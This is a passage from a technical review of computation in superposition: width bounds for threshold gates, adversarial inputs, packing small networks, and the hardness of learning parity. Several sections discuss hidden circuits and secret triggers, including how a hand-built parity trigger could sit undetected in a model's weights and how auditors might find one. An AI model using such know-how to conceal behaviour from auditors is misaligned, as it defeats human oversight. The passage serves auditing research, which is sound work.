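In the limit of many active features, a layer slightly wider than the threshold width almost always works, and a slightly narrower one almost always fails. At realistic sizes the change is more gradual. With 1,024 active features out of $1{,}024^4$, the last row's formula gives a width of about 355,000. At a simulated width of 369,072, the layer with a tuned threshold was fully correct in 3,984 of 4,096 cases, while the layer with its threshold set to 1.5 was fully correct in only 2.

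A test of average accuracy would miss such failures. The average error rate goes to zero as soon as $d$ is much larger than $k$, however many features there are. At a width of 273,387, the tuned layer in the same simulation made at least one mistake in 85% of cases, yet the expected share of wrong outputs was $7 \times 10^{-22}$. The share was this small because almost all the gates had no active input, and such gates are easy to get right.

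The factor $k$ and the logarithm have separate causes. The logarithm comes from the number of reads, so it is much smaller for a circuit with 100 gates than for a layer with a gate for every pair of features. The factor $k$ comes from all the active features in the stored vector, including those the gates never read. A hidden circuit that shares a vector with a model's ordinary features therefore suffers interference from the active ones. If the circuit's own features make up a quarter of all active features, it needs four times the width it would need alone.

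Li and colleagues leave open whether the thresholds for avoiding any error hold for learned feature directions, which are not random. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions from language models. With the best possible linear readout, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, which random directions almost reach. Random directions are therefore a fair model of average interference, though individual features may have much more.

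### AND is cheaper than majority or OR

The same theorem covers any gate that switches on when at least $t$ of its $r$ inputs are active. AND has $t = r$, OR has $t = 1$, and a three-input majority has $t = 2$. With a tuned threshold and $m$ vastly larger than $k$, the width needed to avoid any error is

$$(2r-2t+1)^2 \cdot 2k\log m.$$

The factor in brackets counts inactive inputs. A gate has to distinguish cases where $t$ of its inputs are active, just enough to switch it on, from cases where only $t-1$ are. The first kind has $r-t$ inactive inputs and the second has $r-t+1$, which makes $2r-2t+1$ in total. Each inactive input can contribute an extreme read of about $\sqrt{2k\log m/d}$, and the sum of these reads has to fit into a gap of 1.

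| Gate | Inactive inputs in a near miss | Inactive inputs when just on | Cost in units of $2k\log m$ | Width when $m = k^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | $50\,k\log k$ |
| Three-input AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | $98\,k\log k$ |
| Three-input majority | 2 | 1 | 9 | $162\,k\log k$ |
| Three-input OR | 3 | 2 | 25 | $242\,k\log k$ |

The last column includes the errors from active inputs, and the differences between gates are much smaller there. When $m = k^4$, OR needs about 2.5 times the width of a three-input AND, rather than 25 times. Li and colleagues simulated four gates with 1,024 active features: the two ANDs, majority and a two-input OR. All four failed in at least 96% of cases at 0.9 times the predicted width and succeeded in at least 82% at 1.2 times.

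A secret trigger that requires several conditions at once is an AND, which needs the narrowest vector of any gate in the table. A trigger that fires on any one of several rare conditions is an OR, which needs a wider vector. Parity is not in the same family as AND and OR, because it switches off again when another input becomes active.

### Recovering the features first

When $m = k^4$, a threshold layer of width $18\,k\log k$ can recover every individual feature, while computing the pairwise ANDs directly takes a width of $50\,k\log k$. With 100 active features out of 100 million, these widths are about 8,300 and 23,000.

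Recovery only has to keep the smallest active read above the largest inactive one. A direct AND has to keep the sum of the two smallest active reads above the sum of the largest active and the largest inactive read. This involves three extremes among the active reads instead of one, and gives

$$d > k\left(3\sqrt{2\log k}+\sqrt{2\log m}\right)^2.$$

The difference disappears when $m$ is so large that the inactive read dominates both calculations. It reaches a factor of four when $\log m$ is close to $\log k$.

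An auditor may be able to read ANDs from a vector that is too narrow for a layer of direct gates to compute them reliably. In the example, at a width between 8,300 and 23,000, the auditor could turn every feature into a clean bit and then compute the ANDs from the bits. This takes one threshold unit per feature, or 100 million units. A network that did this would no longer be sharing neurons between features, but an auditor can do it outside the network. A slower method, such as solving an optimisation problem for each input, needs a width of about $2k\log(m/k)$, or 2,800.

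### Inputs chosen to cause errors

These thresholds assume that nobody chose the active features with knowledge of the directions. Someone who knows the directions can choose $k-1$ features that all overlap with one gate in the same direction. Their interference then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. Li and colleagues prove that to be correct on every input, pairwise gates with the threshold at 1.5 need a width of order

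$$k^2\log m.$$

They determine this only up to a constant factor. In the example, $k^2 \log m$ is 184,000, while 33,200 is enough for typical inputs.

The square also appears when a network only stores features, without computing on them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng show that linear readouts need a width of nearly $k^2 \log m$ to recover the features on every possible input. They prove a similar lower bound, of order $k^2\log(m/k)/\log k$, for recovering features with a single layer of thresholds. As long as $k$ is below $\sqrt m$, this bound holds for any linear way of storing the features, so choosing better directions could not remove the square. According to Borobia and colleagues, a separate limit holds at any width $d$. If there are more than $d+1$ features and more than about $d/2$ of them can be active at once, no arrangement of directions lets a linear readout with a threshold recover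 every feature.

A circuit can therefore be reliable in ordinary use and still misfire on an input built from its feature directions. An auditor who knew the directions could look for such inputs. In a real model, though, not every combination of features corresponds to a text that someone could write.

Adler and Shavit's networks are correct on every allowed input, but their width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. Even if each additional active input only doubled the width, 20 more would multiply it by about a million. This growth comes from their construction, and their lower bound contains no such factor. Because of it, we can infer little about layers with hundreds of active inputs from their near-optimal result for two.

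### A nonlinear code with tiny margins

If the stored vector does not have to be a sum of feature directions, a much smaller width is enough. Li and colleagues number the features from 1 to $m$ and represent an active set $S$ by the polynomial

$$p_S(y) = \prod_{l\in S}(y-l)^2.$$

The polynomial $p_S$ is 0 at the number of each active feature and at least 1 at the number of every other feature. Features $i$ and $j$ are therefore both active exactly when $p_S(i)+p_S(j) < \tfrac12$. For given $i$ and $j$, this sum is a weighted sum of the polynomial's coefficients plus a constant, so a single threshold unit can compute whether the inequality holds. The leading coefficient is always 1, so only the other $2k$ coefficients need to be stored.

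For example, if features 2 and 5 are active, the polynomial is

$$(y-2)^2(y-5)^2 = y^4-14y^3+69y^2-140y+100,$$

and the network stores $-14$, $69$, $-140$ and $100$. At 2 and at 5 the polynomial is 0, so the gate for that pair switches on. At 3 it is 4, so the gate for 2 and 3 stays off.

The code is useless in practice because the slightest rounding would destroy the answer. With 100 active features out of 100 million, the coefficients can have about 1,600 digits, while the gate has to distinguish 0 from 1. But the construction shows that the task does not require the factor $\log m$, which comes from storing features along random directions. Li and colleagues also prove that any code needs a width of order $k$ when $m$ is vastly larger than $k$ and the number of threshold units is at most a power of $m$. Whether a vector is too narrow to hold some computation therefore depends on how precise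 the activations are and which readouts are allowed.

### Several layers

Sparse inputs can produce much less sparse outputs. If 100 features are active, so are 4,950 pairwise ANDs. By Li and colleagues' formula, a network would need a width of about 790,000 to write all the ANDs into a new vector and read them back reliably, more than thirty times the width needed to compute them. A deep network cannot keep computing every pair and has to select a few ANDs to pass on, so the counting bound applies to it.

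Errors also carry over from layer to layer. If each layer of AND neurons doubles them, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.64 after six layers, and 0 can no longer be reliably distinguished from 1. Thresholds like those in Adler and Shavit's networks prevent this growth.

For circuits built from thresholds, Li and colleagues prove that depth costs little width. In their model, each gate writes its output once, in a direction of its own, into a vector that all layers share. Let $K$ be the largest number of outputs active in the vector at any time, and $Q$ the total number of times that gates read from it. With two-input gates and thresholds halfway between the values to be separated, a width slightly above

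$$16\,K\log Q$$

is enough. The proof imagines a run in which every earlier gate was right. In that run each read has a tiny chance of failing, and the chances still add up to a tiny total. If no read fails, the real run is identical to the imagined one, layer after layer. A hundred times as many reads adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. But $K$ keeps growing with depth unless the network erases outputs that it no longer needs. The theorem also gives each gate its own threshold unit, so it limits the width of the shared vector and not the number of neurons.

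Hänni and colleagues let gates share neurons. They insert error-correction layers between the computing layers to push each value back towards 0 or 1. A network of width $d$ can then simulate circuits with about $d^{1.5}$ features per layer, up to logarithmic factors, and with depth up to any fixed power of $d$. Their appendix is unfinished, so this result is less secure than Li and colleagues' theorems. Both methods work only for values from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1. A correction layer can't repair a quantity that may take any value, because an error in it can't be distinguished from a genuine difference.

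### Approximate values and exact bits

Adler and Shavit's networks handle nearly $d^2$ features per layer of width $d$, while Hänni and colleagues' handle $d^{1.5}$. At a width of 10,000, that is 100 million features instead of one million, before logarithmic factors. The gap comes largely from what each design requires of a readout. Borobia and colleagues distinguish between approximating a feature's value and deciding whether the feature is active. Only the decision can be exact, because when features far outnumber dimensions, a linear readout leaves interference of at least about $1/\sqrt d$ between some of them.

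A rough calculation shows how this affects capacity. Suppose each feature switches on $s$ neurons, and a readout averages over them. Two features share a neuron with a probability of about $s^2/d$, and one shared neuron adds an error of $1/s$. The typical error is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{d}}\cdot\frac1s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

whatever $s$ is. In the next layer, each neuron collects readouts from about $ms/d$ features. If their errors have random signs, they add up to

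$$\sqrt{\frac{ms}{d}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\sqrt{ms}}{d},$$

which is small only if $m$ is well below $d^2/s$. A network can therefore handle more features if each one uses fewer neurons.

If every readout must be accurate to within about $1/\sqrt d$, a single shared neuron cannot add more error than that, so $s$ must be at least $\sqrt d$ and $m$ can reach about $d^{1.5}$. If a threshold follows the readout, errors of up to a quarter are harmless. About $\log m$ neurons per feature are then enough to make larger errors rare, and $m$ can come close to $d^2$.

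A second reason for universal AND to use $\sqrt d$ neurons per feature is that any two features must share some neurons for their AND to be readable. One construction achieves $d^{1.5}$, but this is not a proven upper limit for networks that work with approximate values. The counting bound limits the thresholded networks to about $d^2$.

### Packing whole networks into one

A concealed computation might be more than a list of gates. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the idea from single gates to complete small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. The construction packs $T$ small networks, each with $n$ parameters, into one large network. If at most $z$ of them are in use on any input, the large network needs about

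$$z\,T\,n$$

parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

Each small network gets a random subspace of the large network's residual stream, and a group of random neurons in the large network represents each of the small network's neurons. The large network recovers a small network's neuron value by averaging over the corresponding group. If few small networks are in use, most neurons in the group have the right value. The small networks must tolerate some noise because their subspaces overlap and their groups share neurons.

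The method saves neurons but not parameters. For example, 1,000 small networks with ten neurons per layer and ten residual dimensions each would need 10,000 neurons per layer if placed side by side. If five are in use at a time, the packed version needs about 700 neurons per layer and as many residual dimensions, ignoring logarithms. But it has five times as many parameters as the small networks combined. Apollo Research therefore says there is no superposition among parameters, which agrees with the counting bound.

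A small network's layers do not have to line up with the large network's layers, so its calculation could be half finished at any layer an auditor inspects, and the activations there might look like nonsense. The large network's parameters, however, are a sum of one part per small network, so a method that split the parameters instead of the activations might recover the parts, if trained networks have the same structure.

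Apollo Research describes its argument as only "sort-of" a proof, and its analysis of several layers turned out to be wrong because it assumed that the noise entering each layer stays small. Every layer contains the weights of all $T$ small networks, including those not in use, and all of these weights pass noise on. If each small network has $c$ neurons per layer and the large one has $d$, the noise can grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{Tc/d}$ per layer. This factor is greater than 1 whenever the small networks have more neurons in total than the large one, and it is almost 4 in the example.

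A sequel in 2025 repaired the construction. It requires small networks that are not in use to ignore small amounts of noise, so that the ReLU keeps their neurons at exactly zero. Any two small networks share at most one neuron for each of their own, and the assignment changes from layer to layer. Noise can now travel only through neurons that belong to a small network in use. From the second layer on, it is about

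$$\frac{c\sqrt{zT}}{d},$$

and it accumulates slowly with depth. The large network can then hold about $d^2/(zc^2)$ small networks if typical errors have to be small, and about $d^2/(z^2c^2)$ if every error has to be. These figures leave out logarithms, and they are estimates that treat many of the errors as independent, not theorems. The largest source of noise is absent from the first layer, where the designer can place the inputs freely. Experiments on networks with a single layer of computation therefore cannot show whether training finds a way to control it.

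### A test with rotations

A later simulation tested the repaired construction with weights set by hand. Each small network had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector five times by a fixed angle when an on/off signal was on. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 of these small networks, which would have needed 2,228 neurons per layer if run separately.

The average result beat a trivial guess for the first four rotations with one small network in use, and for the first three with two or three in use. All 557 beat the trivial guess for only two rotations with one in use, and for only one rotation with two in use. With three in use, at least one of the 557 did not beat it even at the first rotation.

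The noise matched the estimates while it was small and then grew much faster. Once it was strong enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let more noise through and switched on others. Correction layers might protect the on/off signals for longer, but they could not restore the vectors, because the vectors may point in any direction.

The estimate of $d^2/(zc^2)$ would allow 62,500 small networks here with one in use, about a hundred times as many as the simulation held. The construction worked well only when $T(c/d)^2$ was below about 0.004. At a width of 1,000, this means 250 small networks, the same number that would fit if each had its own neurons, so sharing neurons gained nothing. But the limit grows with the square of the width. If the 0.004 threshold also held at a width of 10,000, 25,000 small networks would fit, ten times as many as without sharing.

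## Parity: hard to compute under interference and hard to learn

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is XOR. Parity flips whenever any one of its bits flips, so misreading a single bit makes the answer wrong. AND is much less sensitive to such errors. For example, if ten bits are all off, misreading one of them leaves their AND at 0.

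Interference can corrupt a network's computation of parity even if someone has chosen the weights well. Separately, gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, often fails to find such weights even though they exist.

### XOR is cheap wherever AND is

XOR is a weighted sum of its inputs and their AND:

$$x \text{ XOR } y = x + y - 2\,(x \text{ AND } y).$$

The XOR of two bits $x$ and $y$ is $x + y - 2(x \wedge y)$, which gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ when both bits are on. An auditor who can read $x$, $y$ and their AND with linear readouts can therefore combine the three readouts to read their XOR. If each readout has an error of at most $e$, the error in the XOR is at most $e + e + 2e = 4e$.

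Hänni and colleagues' universal-AND layer therefore also makes every pairwise XOR readable, provided the original inputs are still available beside it, as they usually are in a transformer's residual stream. Even a random layer makes ANDs readable, so a probe that finds the XOR of two features in a language model may have found only a by-product.

### Longer parities as sums of ANDs

The same approach works for more bits, but the coefficients grow. For three bits,

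$$\text{parity}(x,y,z) = x + y + z - 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz,$$

where each product is an AND. For $r$ bits, the sum has one term for every non-empty subset $T$ of the bits:

$$\text{parity}(x_1,\dots,x_r) = \sum_{T} (-2)^{|T|-1} \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

If every term has a read error of at most $e$ and all the errors push the same way, the total error is

$$e\,\frac{3^r - 1}{2}.$$

Independent errors with random signs partly cancel, and the total is then typically about $e\sqrt{(5^r-1)/4}$.

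| Bits $r$ | Terms in the sum | Largest possible error | Typical error with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | $4e$ | $2.4e$ |
| 3 | 7 | $13e$ | $5.6e$ |
| 5 | 31 | $121e$ | $28e$ |
| 10 | 1,023 | $29{,}524e$ | $1{,}562e$ |

The network can tell 0 from 1 only if the total error stays below one half. For ten bits, this requires the read error $e$ to be below 0.000017 in the worst case, or below about 0.0003 if the errors have random signs. If read errors shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width, even the looser bound requires a width of about $5^{10}$, or ten million.

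A network could avoid this by passing each AND through a threshold before adding the results, because a sum of exact bits is exact. But that would take 1,023 thresholds for a single ten-bit parity.

### Counting the active bits

A network can also add up the $r$ bits first and then check whether the total $s$ is odd. Since $s$ is a whole number between 0 and $r$, a zigzag function does the job:

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-r+1).$$

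The parity of $r$ bits depends only on their sum $s$. It is 0 at $s=0$, 1 at $s=1$, 0 at $s=2$ and so on. A network with one hidden layer can represent this function with $r$ ReLUs, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives $r$ as the minimum width.

Because the zigzag never rises or falls faster than its input, it does not amplify errors. The errors come from the sum. If $k$ features are active in the stored vector, interference on a sum of $r$ reads is typically about $\sqrt{rk/d}$, by the formula in *The Ball and the Box*. The gap between neighbouring totals stays at 1 however many bits there are, so an error above 0.5 usually gives the wrong parity. With a width of 10,000 and 50 active features, and treating the interference as normally distributed, the results are:

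| Bits $r$ | Typical interference on the sum | Chance of a wrong parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | less than one in a million |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 45% |

At 100 bits, the circuit's answer is barely more accurate than a random guess. The circuit still does far better than the sum of ANDs, because its error grows with the square root of $r$ rather than exponentially. But its $r$ ReLUs compute only this one parity, even though the stored vector also holds other features.

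### Cleaning up before computing

Neither calculation proves that parity is impossible in superposition. In the 100-bit example, a single read has a typical error of only 0.07. Two ReLUs per bit,

$$5\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.4) - 5\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.6),$$

turn anything below 0.4 into exactly 0 and anything above 0.6 into exactly 1. All 100 bits would then be right on all but about one input in a million, and the zigzag in the next layer would receive an exact total. The whole circuit has 300 ReLUs. It is reliable at a width where the direct sum fails, but it needs neurons of its own.

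A deeper network can also combine the bits two at a time. Each XOR takes three threshold gates: an OR, an AND, and a gate that switches on when the OR is on and the AND is off. Parity of ten bits takes nine XORs, or 27 gates, which add at most 18 active outputs to the shared vector. With 50 other features active, the width of $16\,K\log Q$ from *The Ball and the Box*, for $K$ active outputs and $Q$ reads, is about 3,600. This figure is rough because the theorem holds in the limit of many active features, but it is far below the ten million that the sum of ANDs would need.

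Parity is also easier to compute if few of its bits are ever active at once. If at most two of ten bits are active at once, every AND of three or more bits is 0 and the network can leave it out. The largest possible error then falls from $29{,}524e$ to $100e$. The counting circuit needs only two ReLUs instead of ten, but the interference on the sum falls only if fewer features are active in the whole vector. With five active features instead of 50, interference on a sum of 100 bits falls from 0.71 to 0.22.

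There seems to be no theorem yet on how wide a network must be to compute parity in superposition. Adler and Shavit's counting bound also applies to a long list of different parities in any chosen order, but it is very weak for a single parity. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten bits out of 1,000, so the bound implies only that an architecture that can compute any one of these parities needs at least 78 bits of parameters.

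The closest research is on noisy circuits. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (2021) derives a minimum number of neurons for computing parity when each neuron sometimes fails. In its example, the minimum is lowest with four layers, at about 61 neurons. The result does not apply directly to interference, because these failures are random and interference depends on which other features are active.

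Noise makes parity harder to compute reliably as the number of bits grows. If a network misreads each bit independently with a probability of 1%, its answer is right 91% of the time for ten bits but only 57% of the time for 100.

### A secret subset

In the usual version of the learning problem, $r$ of $n$ bit positions are chosen in secret. The learner sees uniformly random $n$-bit strings, each labelled with the parity of the bits at those positions, and has to predict the parity for new strings.

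As Barak and colleagues point out, correlations give a learner no feedback until the whole subset is right. Suppose the secret bits are 2, 5 and 9, and the learner guesses 2, 5 and 7. The guess predicts the wrong parity whenever bits 7 and 9 differ, which happens half the time. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as for a guess with no correct bits.

Gradient descent depends on such feedback. At each step, it changes every weight to reduce the average error on the examples. With a squared error, the secret subset affects the gradient only through the correlation between the labels and how the output changes with each weight. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so any one function's squared correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. If there are $M$ possible subsets, the correlation with the secret subset's parity is therefore typically at most about $1/\sqrt{M}$.

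*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) cites a theorem that turns this into a limit on the gradient for any network architecture. If the secret parity is one of $M$, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret has an average squared size of at most $F^2/M$, where $F$ bounds how fast the output changes with the weights.

An average over $N$ examples has sampling noise of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it takes roughly $M$ examples to notice a correlation of $1/\sqrt{M}$. For 100 bits, the numbers grow quickly:

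| Secret bits $r$ | Possible subsets $M$ | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 50 | $1.0 \times 10^{29}$ | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |

A learner given enough time can still succeed when there are only a few secret bits, but the signal becomes exponentially small when the number of secret bits grows in proportion to $n$.

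Theorists study this limit with statistical queries. Each query returns an average over examples, with some error, and the learner has no access to individual examples. According to Barak and colleagues, such a learner needs on the order of $n^r$ queries if the error has a constant size. With access to individual examples, about 18 are enough in principle to find three secret bits out of 100, because there are 161,700 candidates and each label can rule out about half of those that remain.

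### Linear algebra finds the subset

If no label is wrong, ordinary linear algebra solves the game. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it does not. Each example is then an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three bits, the examples might be:

- 110 has parity 1, so $s_1 + s_2$ is odd.
- 011 has parity 1, so $s_2 + s_3$ is odd.
- 111 has parity 0, so $s_1 + s_2 + s_3$ is even.

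Comparing the first and third equations gives $s_3 = 1$. The second then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the secret bits are 1 and 3. For $n$ bits, slightly more than $n$ random examples almost always suffice, and solving the equations takes about $n^3$ steps. This works because the method combines individual examples exactly, whereas a gradient averages over them.

Wrong labels break the method, because the error in one false equation spreads to the others. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe any method needs a number of steps that grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $r$, even when only a very small share of the labels is wrong.

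The gradient proofs also have gaps. Kim and Suzuki note that the theorem they build on holds for certain errors that an adversary adds to the gradient, and ordinary rounding errors might do less damage. They also cite a result by Abbe and Sandon that neural networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, can solve parity in polynomial time. The hardness results therefore apply to training with averaged, slightly inaccurate gradients, and not to everything a network could do with single examples.

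### Sparse features are easier to learn from

The game assumes that every bit is a fair coin flip. Features in superposition are usually off, which makes their parity easier to learn. If each of ten bits is independently on with a probability of 5%, at most two are on in 99% of cases. In most cases, either none is on and the parity is 0, or one is on and the parity is 1.

Each secret bit now has a correlation of 0.18 with the parity, compared with zero if the bits were fair coin flips. Gradient descent can detect that correlation from a few hundred examples, so a learner could find the relevant bits one at a time and then face a much smaller problem. Barak and colleagues also mention several studies in which networks learned parities efficiently from inputs that were not uniformly random. The difficulty of the game is therefore little evidence that a parity of rare features is hard to learn.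 It is most relevant to features that are on about half the time, which are also the hardest to keep in superposition.

### What small networks learned

In 2022, Barak and colleagues showed that ordinary training comes close to the statistical-query limit when the secret subset is small. They trained several kinds of networks on up to 30 bits, of which two to four were secret. Most of the network designs solved the problem within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 trials, with at least one learning rate. The others did so only when each step used at least 16 examples. The number of steps grew roughly like $n$ to a power proportional to $r$, though the growth became steeper on larger problems.

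Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Despite this sudden rise, the network was not searching blindly until it got lucky. If it had been, some of the million trials would have succeeded unusually early, and none did.

Barak and colleagues explain the steady progress with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Each bit is +1 or −1, so the parity is the product of the $r$ secret bits. The gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of that bit times the parity, over inputs that switch the neuron on. Multiplying the parity by a secret bit cancels that bit, since $(\pm 1)^2 = 1$, and leaves a product of $r-1$ bits. Multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of $r+1$ bits. The neuron's on/off state correlates more strongly with the shorter product.

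With two secret bits out of 31, the gradient's size is 0.072 for the secret bits and 0.0025 for the others. With four, the sizes are 0.0025 and 0.0003. The gap between secret and other bits is then about 32 times smaller, so detecting it takes about a thousand times as many examples. During training, the weights of the secret bits slowly grow relative to the others long before accuracy improves.

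A wider network can learn from fewer examples because some of its neurons will, by chance, respond more strongly to the secret bits. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves that a learner can succeed with a wide network and few examples, a narrow network and many examples, or something in between. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient reaches the theoretical limit.

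Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the width needed to represent a parity with the width needed to discover it. Once the secret bits are known, a width of order $r$ is enough, however many other bits there are. To discover them, a two-layer network needs roughly

$$N \cdot R \approx n^{r-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $R$ is the effective width, which counts how many substantially different functions the neurons compute. The relation leaves out logarithms and constants that depend on $r$. For three secret bits out of 100, the product is of order 10,000.

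The lower limit on the width comes from a theorem about a learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its first layer when those gradients are all zero. To convert the noise level into a number of training examples, Singh and colleagues assume that training averages the noise away as it would for a fixed network. Their experiments with three secret bits roughly fit the predicted growth but used at most 11 bits. If the relation holds more widely, a trained model may contain a parity circuit much smaller than the network needed to learn it.

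### Neurons of their own

Once a network has learned a parity, often only a few of its neurons compute it. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with 1,000 neurons on the parity of three out of 40 bits, using 1,000 examples. The networks first fitted the training examples without predicting new ones correctly, and many neurons contributed to their answers. Later, accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. By then, the weights of a few neurons had grown much larger, and those of the other neurons had shrunk.

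To find the neurons that mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. Six neurons remained in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. A simple design uses eight neurons, one for each pattern of three bits, and a variant needs only six, so Merrill and colleagues suspect that training found something similar. A design with four neurons, one of them a constant, adds up the bits and applies a zigzag like the one above, but none of the runs seems to have found it.

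Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, prove a related result. They consider networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their weighted input to the power $r$. Among such networks with the same total size of weights, as measured by a particular norm, the maximum-margin network is the one that separates the correct answer from the wrong one by the largest amount on its worst example. If the layer has at least $2^{r-1}$ neurons, every active neuron in this network reads exactly the secret bits and no others, with weights of equal size. For two bits counted as ±1, such a network can use two neurons:

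$$(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 4x_1x_2.$$

When Morwani and colleagues trained a network on the parity of four out of ten bits, its weights came close to the predicted form.

Both results show dedicated neurons, but each network had to learn only one function and had plenty of neurons for it, so sharing neurons offered no benefit. The results suggest which solutions training tends to find when neurons are plentiful, but not which it would find if thousands of other features had to use the same neurons.

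### Transformers and intermediate steps

Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, computes weighted averages, which are poorly suited to parity. If attention averages 32 bits, flipping one changes the average by only 1/32. Later layers have to turn this small change into a full switch between 0 and 1 at each of the 32 steps from no active bits to all of them. Small errors in the attention weights can therefore produce the wrong answer.

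Barak and colleagues trained small transformers on parities of up to four bits, but these needed larger batches of examples than most of the other networks. Kim and Suzuki tried parities of 8, 16 or 32 secret bits out of 64. With 32 secret bits, a one-layer transformer trained only on the final answer made no progress, and adding layers did not help.

They then divided the task into steps. The model first computes the parity of each pair of secret bits, then combines these results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. For 32 bits this takes 31 steps. The model writes down each result and can read it in later steps, much like a language model that writes out its reasoning. During training, it receives the correct result for every step.

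This makes the search easy. To learn the final answer directly, training has to pick out one of $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible 32-bit subsets. To learn one step, it only has to find the right pair among at most 94 earlier values, which means at most 4,371 possible pairs. Kim and Suzuki prove that if the model receives the correct earlier results as input while it learns each step, one gradient update on slightly more than $n^2$ examples is enough. In a second version, where the model has to continue from its own earlier results, it needs one update for each level of pairing (five for 32 bits) and a check that blocks later steps until the earlier ones work.

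The experiments agreed with this. With 100,000 examples, the model given correct earlier results and the model with the check both solved the 32-bit problem. A third model, trained without either aid, was given the correct answers to the steps only as training targets. It learned some of the early steps but never the final answer, because its errors built up along the chain.

The model that failed when trained on the final answer alone could also apply itself repeatedly and build on its earlier outputs. It had room to compute the steps but lacked feedback on them. The proof that training is slower without such feedback applies only when there are more than about $n^{11}$ examples, or $7 \times 10^{19}$ for 64 bits. For realistic amounts of data, the comparison therefore rests on the experiment.

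Someone must already know the secret bits to provide the correct answers to the steps, and each answer reveals two of those bits or shows how to combine earlier results. Text with worked solutions could provide such answers to a language model. By training on it, the model might learn a parity that it would never have found from final answers alone.

### Circuits that training would not find

These results make it unlikely that gradient descent would learn a long parity of evenly balanced bits from final answers alone. The same goes for a hidden computation that gives no useful training signal until all its parts are right. The argument is much weaker if the computation involves only a few bits, if its inputs are rarely active, or if the training data reward its intermediate results.

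The results do not limit what someone could build by hand, because a person who knows the secret bits does not have to search for them. That person can write a ten-bit parity into ten ReLUs, with 20 more to clean up the inputs if interference is a problem. A model's weights can therefore contain a circuit that training would practically never have produced.

A parity that is hard to learn can still be easy for an auditor to find. Suppose a model misbehaves depending on the parity of ten secret features out of 1,000 candidates. An auditor who only watches the model on random inputs is playing the secret-subset game, which linear algebra can solve only if the observations are free of errors. But an auditor who can switch features on and off can test any one input, then flip each feature in turn. The behaviour changes exactly when the flipped feature is in the secret set, so 1,001 tests reveal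 all ten. The auditor must know the candidate features and be able to change each without disturbing the others, which is much harder in a language model than in a string of bits.

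## Experiments on small trained networks

The proofs about pairwise AND use hand-designed or random weights. Experiments on networks small enough to analyse show that gradient descent sometimes also finds solutions that share neurons. Whether it does depends on how sparse the features are and how heavily the training objective penalises large errors compared with small ones.

### The absolute-value network

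Elhage and colleagues ran an early test in 2022. They trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. This requires a nonlinear step, and a network with dedicated neurons needs two for each feature:

$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

Elhage and colleagues found that training produced monosemantic neurons when the features were dense, and neurons that served several features at once when the features were sparse. They concluded that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a larger network with far fewer connections per neuron.

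This network also has a ReLU at its output, which can cut off small interference. Several later experiments left that ReLU out and gave different results.

### Fifty neurons and one hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wanted a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, to test a method of splitting up weights. Their network has 50 neurons and 100 inputs. Each input $x_i$ is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, and the network has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each one. A fixed random embedding gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. This stream carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, which supplies the $x_i$ term, so the 50 neurons have to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

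The obvious solution gives 50 functions one neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better than this baseline and treated all the features about equally. For an input of 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2.

This looked like computation in superposition, but Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should. They could not determine whether this was true, and used the term "compressed computation" to avoid confusion. They had also chosen a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the baseline at that size.

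### Where the advantage came from

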